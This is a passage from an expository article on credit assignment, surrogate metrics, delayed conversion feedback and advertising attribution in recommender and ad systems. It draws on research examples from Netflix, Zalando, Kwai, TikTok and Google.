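Suppose a service recommends long history podcasts mainly to people with long commutes, who would have kept listening anyway. If the learner's data leave out the commute, the podcasts will be more common among people who stayed, and their hindsight ratio will be above 1 even though recommending them didn't cause anyone to stay. This can't happen in the theory, because the policy chooses based only on the recorded state and otherwise at random. But it can easily happen in company logs if an older system or a human editor used information that nobody saved.

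Return redistribution can also credit an action for a change it didn't cause. Someone may start a new job and listen twice as much, so that the predicted return jumps just after an unremarkable recommendation, which then gets the credit. These errors average out over many users if they are unrelated to what the system chose, but they add noise to every individual score. Simple commercial rules are worse. Last-click attribution, for example, credits an advertisement only because it was the last one clicked.

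Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, designed a task to separate skill from luck. An agent's first action leads either to a skill branch, where its last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0, or to a luck branch, where a coin flip decides the reward whatever the agent does. The last action on the luck branch clearly deserves no credit, yet most of the established methods they compared, including RUDDER and hindsight credit, gave it some. They also argue that the first action deserves more credit when it leads to the skill branch than when it leads to the luck branch. That is less clear, because an agent that acts at random earns 0.5 on average on either branch.

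Their own method replays a sequence with some actions replaced, keeping chance events the same wherever the replay still matches the original. It then averages each action's effect over different combinations of the others, using a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. For example, if a reward required both getting a key and opening a door, the two actions would share the credit equally. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had earlier used information from after an action to subtract the effect of outside events, without replaying the sequence.

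In a 100-step version of the task with noisy rewards, the replay method beat every method the researchers compared it with. Without noise, several of the others did as well or better. On a chain where every step offered a tempting early exit, the replay method was the only one that still worked beyond ten steps, even though every method started with one successful run. It needed fewer episodes there but no less total computation, because it simulated 16 alternative histories for each real one. A recommender company would need a simulator of its users to use this method, and any errors in the simulator would distort how credit is divided among actions.

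Another of their examples shows that credit depends on what the system would have done otherwise. An agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in 13 moves. If the baseline is random behavior, nearly every move gets about the same credit. If the baseline is an agent that already walks toward the goal but ignores walls, the moves after the door get almost none. Similarly, a podcast recommendation may look valuable compared with showing nothing, but worthless compared with recommending the second-best show.

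### Effects too small to see one at a time

Even when an action does affect an outcome, the effect can be too small to detect. In *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019) study a recommender that influences users through their overall satisfaction, which changes slowly and which the system can't observe. They cite long experiments on advertising and YouTube recommendations in which users' behavior kept shifting for months. They estimate that a policy can influence users over 10,000 to 100,000 steps. At 50 recommendations a day, 10,000 steps take 200 days.

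Their model has two kinds of content. "Choc" is immediately appealing but lowers satisfaction, and "Kale" is less appealing but raises it. A running score p records what the user has seen:

p ← 0.9p + 1 after Kale, or 0.9p − 1 after Choc.

Satisfaction is s = 1/(1 + e^(−0.25p)), which lies between 0 and 1. Average engagement is 8s for Choc and 2s for Kale.

A user who sees only Choc ends up with satisfaction of 0.08 and engagement of about 0.6 per recommendation. With only Kale, satisfaction reaches 0.92 and engagement about 1.8. A mixture with roughly a third Choc produces more engagement than either, around 2.8. The long-run differences between policies are therefore large, but the net effect of a single recommendation is small. Recommending Choc once to a moderately satisfied user adds 3 units of engagement immediately and, by a rough calculation, reduces later engagement by about 4. With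 a discount factor of 0.99, the learner has to detect this difference of about 1 in a predicted total of around 270.

The system must also estimate the user's satisfaction from noisy behavior. If its value estimates can be wrong by up to ε, it may choose the wrong action whenever the true values of the two best actions differ by less than 2ε. Observing more users won't remove errors caused by an inadequate summary of each user's history.

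Mladenov and colleagues propose making the gap bigger. The system commits to one choice for k steps, so a poor choice does its damage k times. If satisfaction changes slowly, the same choice is usually best throughout, and the gap grows by a factor of about

(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ),

which is 4.9 for five steps at a discount factor of 0.99. The errors in the learner's estimates need not grow with it, so the better choice becomes visible. In a real recommender, the choice would be a kind of content, or a proportion of each kind, and not the same podcast five times over.

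Holding each choice for k steps makes the system react late when it should change course. If the best achievable value of an action changes by at most L per step, the total loss is at most 2kL/(1 − γ). With five steps and a discount factor γ of 0.99, this is 1,000L, so the guarantee is only useful when users change very slowly. A more flexible version subtracts a penalty from the learner's reward each time it switches. The learner then switches only when the gain exceeds the penalty, so it can still respond to a sudden event.

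In simulations of the Choc and Kale model, committing to an action for several steps nearly doubled performance in the best case. The switching fee helped less, and a fee that was too high was worse than no fee. Mladenov and colleagues suspect that some of the gain from commitment came simply from better data about very high and very low satisfaction. A learner reaches these extremes more often when it explores in runs of five Chocs or five Kales than when it picks at random each time.

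## When an early signal can stand in for a late one

The methods for dividing credit work only once some late outcomes have arrived. To decide sooner, a developer needs an early measurement that leads to the same conclusion as the late outcomes would. Medical researchers have long faced this problem. A cancer trial that counts deaths can take years, while a scan shows much sooner whether a tumor has shrunk.

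Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, set a strict standard for such a substitute, or *surrogate*. A test for an effect of the treatment on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. His working criterion is that, at every time t,

death rate (given surrogate history and treatment) = death rate (given surrogate history).

A tumor's response to a drug can stand in for survival only if it helps researchers predict death and if, once they know it, knowing which drug the patient took doesn't improve the prediction. Tumor response fails this test when a drug shrinks tumors but poisons some patients, because the drug then also affects survival in a way that doesn't depend on the tumor.

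Prentice emphasized that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

Relying on the wrong early signal can be deadly. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that was approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. Few measurements meet Prentice's criteria, and a guideline for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls the criteria conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice".

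### The surrogate index

One measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They use two datasets. Old records contain early measurements and the slow outcome, but not the treatment. A new experiment contains the treatment and the early measurements, but the slow outcome hasn't arrived yet. The method has three steps:

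1. In the old records, fit a model that predicts the slow outcome from the early measurements and each person's prior characteristics.
2. Use the model to predict the slow outcome for each person in the experiment. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

Suppose that in past records, each click in a user's first week is associated with 0.02 more active days over the next two months, and each return visit with 0.5 more. If a new version adds 5 clicks and 0.2 return visits per user in the first week, the predicted effect is 5 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2 more active days per user.

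The prediction is right if three assumptions hold. In the table, W is the treatment, S the early measurements, Y the slow outcome, X the prior characteristics, and O the dataset a person belongs to. Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes a person would have with and without the treatment, and S(1) and S(0) are the corresponding early measurements. ⊥ means "is independent of".

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
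|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | W ⊥ Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1), given X, in the experiment | Among similar people, who gets the treatment has nothing to do with how they would fare |
| Surrogacy | W ⊥ Y, given S and X, in the experiment | For people with the same early measurements, the treatment makes no further difference to the slow outcome |
| Comparability | O ⊥ Y, given S and X | The same early measurements lead to the same slow outcomes in both datasets |

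Random assignment guarantees unconfoundedness. Surrogacy is Prentice's criterion, extended to several measurements. The old records must also include people whose early measurements resemble those of people in the experiment, or the model has to extrapolate. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions can't be tested with the two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the slow outcome. A company can check them only by waiting for the slow outcome in at least some experiments.

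The researchers had such a case in a Californian job-training program from the 1980s, with nine years of follow-up. The trial in Riverside assigned 4,405 welfare recipients to the program and 1,040 to a control group. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results and fitted the index on 13,725 people from three other places, ignoring who had received training. The early measurements were employment, earnings and welfare payments. The slow outcome was the share of the 36 quarters in which a person had work. The program actually raised that share by 6.4 percentage points.

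| Quarters of data | Average effect on employment so far (points) | Effect predicted by the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The program's effect faded, so the average after six quarters was nearly twice the true long-term effect. The index accounted for the fading and came within 0.3 points of the true effect. Its standard error was 0.6 points, half the nine-year measurement's 1.2, because predictions leave out later ups and downs unrelated to the early measurements. But with only one quarter of data, the index was further from the truth than the simple average, and someone without the nine-year results could not have known how long to wait.

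Athey and colleagues used the full data to check the assumptions. Six quarters of early measurements explained almost all of the treatment's association with the slow outcome, leaving 0.4 points unexplained, compared with 5.2 after one quarter. The comparability assumption failed, since people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less than people elsewhere with the same early record. The estimate was still good, perhaps because a shortfall that affects the treated and control groups equally cancels out. But much of the index's precision comes from assuming surrogacy. Without that assumption, the six-quarter data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

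### When the prediction has the wrong sign

Suppose an index uses only clicks, and each extra click predicts 0.02 more active days. A new ranking method adds 5 clicks per user, so the index predicts a gain of 0.10 days. But the method gets those clicks with misleading headlines, which annoy users and directly reduce their active days by 0.30. The true effect is 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20 days.

*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named this the *surrogate paradox*, in which the treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out. Higher surrogate values must go with better outcomes. The treatment must shift the surrogate's whole distribution upward, not only its average. Among people with the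 same surrogate value, the treatment must not make outcomes worse. The misleading headlines break the last condition, because users with the same number of clicks are active for 0.30 fewer days under the new method.

The paradox can also occur when nobody is annoyed. Suppose each click adds no active days for half of the users and 0.04 for the other half. A change adds 20 clicks per user in the first half and removes 10 per user in the second. The average click is still worth 0.02 days and the change still adds 5 clicks per user on average, so the index again predicts a gain of 0.10 days. The true effect is again −0.20 days.

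A more common problem is that people with more free time both click more now and visit more later. If free time accounts for three quarters of the link, each click that the ranking method causes adds only 0.005 days, and the index predicts a gain of 0.10 days when the true gain is 0.025. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that surrogacy can fail in this way even if the change affects later behavior only through clicks. Because the change adds clicks but no free time, users with 20 clicks under the new method have less free time, on average, than users with 20 clicks under the old one, and will be less active later.

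Adding early measurements helps with some of these problems. Athey and colleagues give the example of an index based on informative advertisements, where people who click often go on to buy. Such an index will overrate a clickbait advertisement, but less so if it also includes time spent on the seller's website. Free time is harder to deal with because companies don't observe it. Media companies at the workshop Sigerson and colleagues report on doubted they could ever remove this kind of bias. The researchers also cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the radio service Pandora, in which many methods based on observational data gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign.

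### Learning from past experiments

A company with many completed experiments can also calculate each experiment's effect on clicks and on active days, then fit a line through these pairs of effects. Random assignment gives both groups in an experiment the same free time on average, so free time does not distort the relationship between the true effects.

Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, analyze what the slope of this line means. If changes also affect active days directly, the slope still measures the effect that passes through clicks, as long as the direct effects are unrelated to the effects on clicks. Otherwise the slope combines both kinds of effect, though it can still be useful for prediction. If every past change had directly reduced active days by 0.06 for each click it added, the slope would be 0.02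 − 0.06 = −0.04, and the company would correctly predict a change of −0.20 active days for the misleading headlines. But that slope would be wrong for a change that added clicks without misleading users.

There is a further difficulty, because companies see only estimates of the true effects. Suppose that chance puts slightly more enthusiastic users in the treatment group. Both clicks and active days will then look better there, even if the change did nothing. For experiments with n users each, split equally, Bibaut and colleagues show that

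covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + 4Ω/n,

where Ω is the covariance of the two measurements among individual users. Continuing the free-time example, the true slope is 0.005 and the slope among individual users is 0.02. If noise makes up half of the variation in the estimated click effects, the fitted slope will be 0.0125, which is two and a half times the truth. Running more experiments of the same size only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. With nine times as many users in each experiment, the slope would fall to 0.0065.

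Sigerson and colleagues suggest demonstrating the bias by reshuffling the treatment labels at random. This removes any true effects, but the estimated effects on clicks and active days are still correlated. To avoid the bias, a company can measure the noise covariance from user data and subtract it. It can also split each experiment's users into two random halves, then compare the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on active days in the other. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) shows that without such a step, a company may prefer a bad proxy to a good one just because the bad proxy's noise is more strongly correlated with the slow outcome.

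But correcting for the noise isn't always worthwhile. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied 69 possible proxies in 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando. He illustrates the problem with two proxies whose true covariances with the slow outcome are 1.0 and 0.8. Noise adds 1.0 to the better one and 0.4 to the other, so the observed covariances are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the noise reduces the gap from 0.8 to 0.2, but the uncertainty from having few experiments stays the same. The company would need 16 times as many experiments to rank the two as reliably as it could without the correction.

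In simulations based on Zalando's data, the uncorrected method ranked a pair of proxies correctly 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction. Tests on real experiments pointed the same way, although none of the individual differences was statistically significant. The result depends on the assumption that proxies that track the slow outcome among users also tend to track it when the product changes. This roughly held at Zalando, but it fails for clickbait. A company still needs the correction to estimate how many active days a click is worth.

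Sigerson and colleagues note that a company needs at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and that few companies have enough. Companies also tend to stop tests with bad early results, so the remaining long experiments provide little evidence about harmful changes.

### Blending and pooling

A company sometimes has the slow outcome already but can't measure the effect on it precisely. For example, a subscription service knows at the end of a test who has cancelled, but the difference between the groups is mostly noise. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes basing the decision on a mixture:

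score = a × effect on proxy + (1 − a) × effect on slow outcome.

For large enough experiments, the best weights are approximately proportional to

(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the true effects across experiments, Γ is the column of Σ for the slow outcome, n is the number of users per group, and z is the threshold for launching a change. The term with Ω penalizes noisy measurements and shrinks as the experiment grows. With the settings of Chou's baseline simulation, the formula gives the proxy 93% of the weight at 1,000 users per group and 11% at 20,000. A better proxy gets more weight at any experiment size. Chou concludes that companies with good proxies should run more, smaller experiments, and companies with poor ones should run fewer, larger ones.

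Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, use 196 past experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to predict a change's effect on day 55 from its effects during the first 20 days. Their method finds the past experiments whose early effects changed over time most like those of the new experiment, then fits a line to them to predict the new experiment's late effect from its early ones. It predicted better than versions of the surrogate index that also use only group averages.

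This approach does not require surrogacy. A new ranking method usually stays in place after the test and keeps affecting users in ways that their early behavior may not reveal, which is acceptable if similar past changes did the same. The past experiments don't all have to be comparable, because the approach uses only the closest matches. But it needs many experiments, since each one counts as a single data point, and it assumes that the new change comes from the same population as the old ones. The effects of a new kind of change might match those of the old ones for 20 days and then diverge.

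### Judging by a proxy and training on it

These methods are designed to evaluate a change someone has already made, and they can do that well. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that, in 200 tests at Netflix, conclusions from a 14-day index agreed with 63-day measurements about 95% of the time. But when developers use the index as a reward, the learning system searches for whatever raises it. Each new policy is in effect a new treatment, and Prentice warned that a surrogate that is valid for some treatments may be invalid for others.

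Suppose there are 1,000 possible changes to a recommender, and an index predicts 0.02 more active days for each extra click. In 990 of the changes, the extra clicks come from better recommendations, and none adds more than 10 clicks per user. The other ten use misleading headlines, which add at least 12 clicks per user but also reduce active days by 0.06 per click. The index correctly predicts whether active days will rise or fall for 99% of the changes, but a learner that picks the change with the highest index will always pick a misleading one. If that change adds 12 clicks, the predicted gain is 0.24 active days and the true effect is 0.24 − 0.72 = −0.48.

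Training also makes errors in the index more harmful. Athey and colleagues show that a failure of comparability causes little bias when a treatment barely moves the early measurements, but a learner moves them as far as it can, possibly to values that never occurred in the old records. Sigerson and colleagues describe "metric gaming" in a case where engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60. A team might then send a notification every 7 days, which raises the early figure but means it no longer predicts the later one.

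Developers can refit the index using outcomes from the new policy, but a system that updates every few hours will have changed many times before those outcomes arrive. Using an index to judge experiments also differs only partly in kind from using it to train a system. A company that runs 10,000 experiments a year and keeps whatever scores best on an index is also searching for high scores, though more slowly and with people proposing the changes.

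Training on a surrogate index can succeed. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared targeting policies learned from different measures of revenue. Policies trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo. A policy trained on a surrogate index gave similar results to one trained on actual 18-month revenue, although Sigerson and colleagues note that this comparison had little statistical power. A policy that only decides whom to target also has far fewer ways to exploit an index than a system that can write any headline or reply.

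## Learning from purchases that have not happened yet

In online advertising, the slow outcome is often whether someone who clicks on an advertisement buys the product. The advertising system predicts the probability of a purchase and uses it to decide how much to bid for advertising space. If the prediction is too low, the system bids too little and loses auctions it should have won.

Suppose 10% of clicks lead to a purchase, on average five days later. A company trains its model on the last seven days of clicks and counts every click without a purchase as a failure. With steady traffic and a typical spread of delays, only about 46% of the eventual purchases have happened by the time of training, so the model learns a purchase rate of 4.6%. If the company instead waits 15 days before using a click, it sees 95% of the purchases, but the training data includes no clicks from campaigns that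 started in the last two weeks. Some real products would need an even longer wait. In *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020) found that 13% of the purchases in a public log from Criteo came more than two weeks after the click.

### A purchase probability and a delay

Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) treats a recent click without a purchase as undecided. It models the probability p that the user will ever buy and the delay between click and purchase, both of which depend on the advertisement and the user. The delay follows an exponential distribution with rate λ and mean 1/λ, so an eventual buyer who hasn't bought yet is equally likely to buy in the next hour however long ago the click was. After t days, a share exp(−λt) of eventual buyers have still not bought.

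A click can appear in the log in two ways:

- The user bought after d days. The probability density of this is p × λ exp(−λd).
- The user has not bought after t days. Either the user never will, with probability 1 − p, or the purchase is still to come, with probability p exp(−λt). The total is 1 − p + p exp(−λt).

Training looks for the parameters that make the whole log most probable. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an undecided click will still lead to a purchase:

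P(later purchase | none after t days) = p exp(−λt) / [1 − p + p exp(−λt)].

In the example, p is 0.10 and λ is 0.2 per day. After two days without a purchase, exp(−0.4) is 0.670, so the chance of a later purchase is 0.067/0.967, or 6.9%. After 15 days, exp(−3) is 0.050 and the chance falls to 0.55%.

The same expression determines how much a click with no purchase yet counts in training. At the moment of the click, 1 − p + p exp(−λt) equals 1 whatever p is, so the click provides no information about p. As time passes, the expression approaches 1 − p, the probability of a definite failure. In the example, after two days without a purchase, a click lowers the estimate of p 31% as strongly as a definite failure would, and after 15 days, 94% as strongly.

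The model also needs the dates of completed purchases. In the example, 3.3% of clicks have led to a purchase after two days. The figure would be the same if only 3.3% of users ever bought and all of them bought immediately. Only later purchases can distinguish these cases.

### More flexible delays

Real delays are often far from exponential. In the Criteo log, 30% of purchases came within an hour. An exponential curve that matches this figure has a mean of less than three hours and implies almost no purchases after two weeks. Chapelle's model allows the mean delay to vary by advertisement and user, which helps, but it can't reproduce the daily cycles that Yasui and colleagues point out in the data.

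Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, learn from the data how the purchase rate changes with time after a click. They place smooth bumps along the time axis and learn the height of each from the features of the advertisement and the user. The sum of the bumps is the rate at which the remaining buyers buy at each moment. Training alternates between calculating the chance that each click without a purchase will lead to one later and refitting the model with those chances as partial labels. A click with a 6.9% chance counts as 6.9% of a success and 93.1% of a failure.

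The test measured *log loss*, the kind of penalty Mann and colleagues used to score forecasts. On Criteo clicks from recent campaigns, the flexible model scored 0.2575, a model that ignored delay scored 0.2818, and the exponential model did worst at 0.3689. Across all campaigns, the flexible and exponential models were almost equal, at 0.3438 and 0.3450. This is weak evidence for either model, because the test treated purchases made after its last day as if they had not happened, and so penalized models that correctly predicted them.

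### Reweighting and correcting labels

Yasui and colleagues change how much each click counts in training and keep the prediction model the same. Their method, *importance weighting*, corrects for training data whose mix of labels differs from that of the data the model will be used on. Of 1,000 two-day-old clicks in the example, 33 have led to purchases so far and 967 have not, but the final counts will be 100 and 900. Each click with a purchase therefore gets a weight of 100/33, or about 3, and each click without one gets 900/967, or about 0.93.

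The company doesn't yet know which new clicks will lead to purchases, so the researchers estimate the weights from older data. They take the clicks up to a week ago, check which purchases had not yet arrived by then, and train a classifier to predict which labels were still wrong at that point. This requires no assumption about the shape of the delay curve. On the Criteo log, the method had a log loss of 0.3928, compared with 0.3989 for Chapelle's model and 0.4076 for a model that ignored delay. It trained in about 2 hours, while Chapelle's model took about 140 hours.

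In a 14-day live test, a model that corrected for delay bid higher and bought more advertising than one that ignored it. Conversions rose by 31% and advertising costs by 28%. The 2% fall in cost per conversion was not statistically significant.

Twitter needed fresher models still. Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, studied late clicks on video advertisements, where even a five-minute delay in updating the model could do a lot of damage. Their system enters each advertisement in the training data as a failure as soon as it appears, and enters it again as a success if a click arrives. If the true click rate is 10%, then 1,000 advertisements produce 1,000 failures and 100 successes, and the model learns a rate b of 100/1,100, or 9.1%. The true rate is

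p = b/(1 − b),

which gives 10% again. The system can also correct the error during training, by giving successes a weight of 1 + p and failures a weight of (1 − p)(1 + p), with the model's own prediction as p.

In a one-week live test, the weights raised revenue per thousand requests by 55.1% and the formula by 54.4%, compared with no correction. These figures probably overstate the practical gain, since the test left out advertisers' budgets and few companies would leave such an error uncorrected. Another correction did about as well as these two on stored data, but its training became unstable after two days of live use.

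*Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) seeks to balance accurate labels with an up-to-date model. If the system waits two days before first labeling each of 1,000 clicks, it enters 33 successes and 967 failures, then adds 67 late successes. Only those 67 clicks start with the wrong label, instead of 100. In *Real Negatives Matter* (2021), Gu, Sheng and colleagues also re-enter clicks that turned out to be real failures.

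A company can also divide the waiting period into intervals and train a separate output for each one as soon as its labels are complete. In the example, 3.3% of users buy in the first two days. Of those who haven't, 6.4% buy in the next 13 days, and of those who still haven't, 0.55% buy later. The overall probability of a purchase is 1 − (0.967 × 0.936 × 0.9945), or 10%. Last week's clicks can already train the output for the first two days, but not the one for the last interval. *MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second task, such as predicting a user's engagement, because purchases are too rare to train each output well. The method matched the accuracy of Yasui and colleagues' weights.

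### The strongest recent method

TWICE, the method Li and colleagues developed for Kwai, labels each click once, an hour after it happens. The label records only whether the user bought within that hour, and the model relies on the relation

P(buys within an hour) = P(buys within 30 days) × share of buyers who buy within an hour.

A small separate model learns the last term from purchases as they arrive, no matter how old the click is. The delays in these purchases are a biased sample because the number of clicks changes from day to day. Suppose that half of all buyers take one day and half take ten, and that yesterday had twice as many clicks as the day ten days ago. Two thirds of today's purchases will then have a one-day delay, so buyers will seem faster than they are. TWICE corrects for this using an estimate of how many buyers the clicks from each earlier period will eventually produce.

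Li and colleagues compared TWICE with ten other methods. The lower benchmark was a model trained on one-hour labels without correction. The upper benchmark was an "oracle" that received the final labels immediately, which no real system could do. The table shows how far some of the methods closed the gap in log loss between the two benchmarks. MISS, the strongest of the other methods, combines predictions from several waiting periods.

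| Method | Criteo log | Industrial log |
|---|---|---|
| Chapelle's model | 24% | 5% |
| Yasui and colleagues | 43% | 29% |
| *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction* | 54% | 39% |
| MISS | 70% | 69% |
| TWICE | 90% | 90% |

In an eight-day live test on 10% of Kwai's traffic, TWICE raised conversions by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9%, counted after the full 30-day wait. The earlier live tests showed much larger gains of 31% and 55%, but Kwai's existing model already used weights similar to those of Yasui and colleagues. Most of the benefit seems to come from correcting for delay at all, though a 2% gain is still a lot of money for a large advertising system.

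Some outcomes keep changing after the purchase. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies purchases that buyers on the shopping app Taobao may return for a refund. An early estimate of how many purchases buyers will keep is too low if it misses late purchases and too high if it misses late refunds. The researchers predict purchases and refunds separately, then multiply the purchase probability by 1 minus the refund probability. In a simple test, this method overestimated kept purchases by 4%, compared with 24% for a model that predicted them directly. The direct model couldn't distinguish someone who never bought from someone who bought and returned the item.

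Progressive feedback helps when the outcome is a total that builds up over time. *Temporary Adaptation with Partial Feedback for Long-Term Value Prediction in Live Streaming* (2026) fills in unfinished totals with estimates based on users' behavior so far. Their typical error was 34% to 66% lower than that of a model without the partial totals.

### Several advertisements before one purchase

All of these models require each purchase to be matched to a click. When a buyer has seen several advertisements, the company faces a credit assignment problem, which advertisers call *attribution*. The rule it uses to assign credit affects what the system learns. If all the credit goes to the last click, every earlier click is labeled a failure in the training data.

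Suppose 1,000 people shopping for running shoes see a video ad and then a search ad, and 80 of them click the search ad and buy. Last-click attribution credits the search ad with all 80 purchases, while an equal split credits each ad with 40.

The company then runs an experiment in which it randomly withholds one or both advertisements from similar shoppers. For every 1,000 people in each group, there are 40 purchases with neither advertisement, 60 with only the video, 50 with only the search advertisement and 80 with both. The two advertisements together therefore cause 40 of the 80 purchases, and the other 40 would have happened anyway.

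The video's Shapley value is 25 purchases, the average of the 20 it adds if it comes first (60 − 40) and the 30 it adds if it comes second (80 − 50). The search advertisement adds 10 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 15.

Companies often apply the same rule to ordinary logs, where nobody assigned the advertisements at random. People who see a search advertisement have usually searched for the product, so they were already more likely to buy. Suppose the logs show 10 purchases per 1,000 people who saw neither advertisement, 20 for the video alone, 70 for the search advertisement alone and 80 for both. The Shapley value now credits the search advertisement with 60 purchases per 1,000 people and the video with 10.

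| Purchases per 1,000 people | Video | Search | No advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last click | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Equal split | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Shapley value, from logs | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Shapley value, from the experiment | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Lost if the company withholds only this advertisement | 30 | 20 | – |

The last row is the most useful for deciding whether to stop one of the advertisements. Its figures add up to 50 because each advertisement works better alongside the other, although the two together cause only 40 purchases. The Shapley value avoids this double counting, which makes it convenient for dividing credit, but it doesn't predict what would happen if the company dropped either advertisement.

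### What logs cannot show about cause

Logs record who saw an advertisement and who bought, but not who would have bought without seeing it. More data and better models don't necessarily fix this. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer on almost 2,000 advertising campaigns at Meta. In that work, sophisticated models' estimates of the effects of advertisements were off by 488% to 948% when the models had no experimental data.

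An *incrementality test* measures the effect of an advertisement directly, by randomly withholding it from some people and comparing total purchases. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared TikTok's attribution figures for new users with 18 rounds of such tests. In the eight results it reports in detail, attribution overstated the effect of advertising by 179% to 334%, so 64% to 77% of the new users credited to advertising would have come anyway. In the shoe example, last-click attribution overstates the effect of the search advertisement by 300%, which is within this range.

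*Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) points out that withholding advertisements at random also lets a company compare sales wherever they occur. If an advertisement on one site leads someone to buy the product on another, the first site's log may not include the purchase, but the advertiser's total sales will. However, these tests are expensive because the company gives up part of its audience, and the results are often imprecise. They also measure a whole campaign, so if a buyer saw five advertisements, the tests can't show which ones mattered.

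Large companies therefore use a sample of experiments to correct their daily attribution figures. TikTok's researchers trained a model to predict experimental results from daily data. On later experiments, its errors in the same eight cases ranged from −7% to 10%. Amazon has run hundreds of thousands of experiments and looks for the mixture of attribution rules that best predicts their results. In an invented example by Lewis and colleagues, the best mixture is 0.6 times the last-touch credit plus 0.4 times the credit from a machine learning model. If a customer sees a brand advertisement and then a product advertisement, last-touch attribution gives the brand advertisement no credit. If the machine learning model gives it 0.3, its final credit is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Experiments can check the total credit for a campaign, but its division among individual advertisements still depends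 on the attribution models.

Developers can also train a model on labels from several attribution rules at once. *See Beyond a Single View* (2025) does this with four rules at Taobao, and *MAC* (2026) provides a public dataset for comparing such methods. The extra labels give the model more information about the path to a purchase, but they come from the same log, with credit for purchases divided differently.

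Correcting for delay also doesn't show which purchases the advertisements caused. Even the oracle, with every final label, would predict only that 8% of the shoe shoppers who see both advertisements will buy, not that half of those buyers would have bought anyway. A system that bids according to its predictions will pay the most to reach people who are already likely to buy. In the live test at Kwai, Li and colleagues assigned traffic to two prediction models, so the 2.1% increase in conversions is good evidence that TWICE finds more clicks that lead to purchases. Kwai would also have to show some users no advertisement to learn how many of those purchases the advertisements caused.

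## How often early and late effects disagree in long experiments

A randomized experiment shows what a change causes, but only until the experiment ends. Sigerson and colleagues cite practitioners from 13 organizations who report that most online experiments last two weeks or less, and users may still be getting used to the change by then. A few companies have kept experiments running for months or years, long enough to compare early effects with late ones.

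### Advertisements on Google

A search engine that shows more ads usually gets more clicks on them immediately. Over the following months, users may learn to ignore the ads, which Google's researchers call *ads blindness*, or learn that they are worth clicking, called *ads sightedness*. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that running an A/B test for several months and watching how the gap between the groups changes isn't enough to measure this learning, because the immediate effect of the extra ads also varies with the season and with other updates to the search engine, which can easily hide the effect of learning.

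One solution is to switch both groups to the same version after the test, so any remaining difference in behavior must come from what they saw before. But this gives no results until the test is over. To track learning during the test, Google's researchers added another group that also sees the new version. They pick new members for it each day from a large pool of people who otherwise see the old version. Each day, this group and the long-term group see the same thing and differ only in what they are used to.

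In an invented example, people with the old version click on an advertisement in 10% of searches on day 90. People who see the new version only that day click in 14%, and people who have seen it for 90 days click in 12%. The immediate effect is 14 − 10 = 4 percentage points, and the learned effect is 12 − 14 = −2 points. If Christmas shopping adds a point to clicks on the new version, it does so in both groups that see it, so the learned effect is still −2 points.

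Google tried this with ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. Each time, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level along a curve of roughly this form, with a similar learning rate k:

learned effect after t days = final effect × (1 − exp(−kt)).

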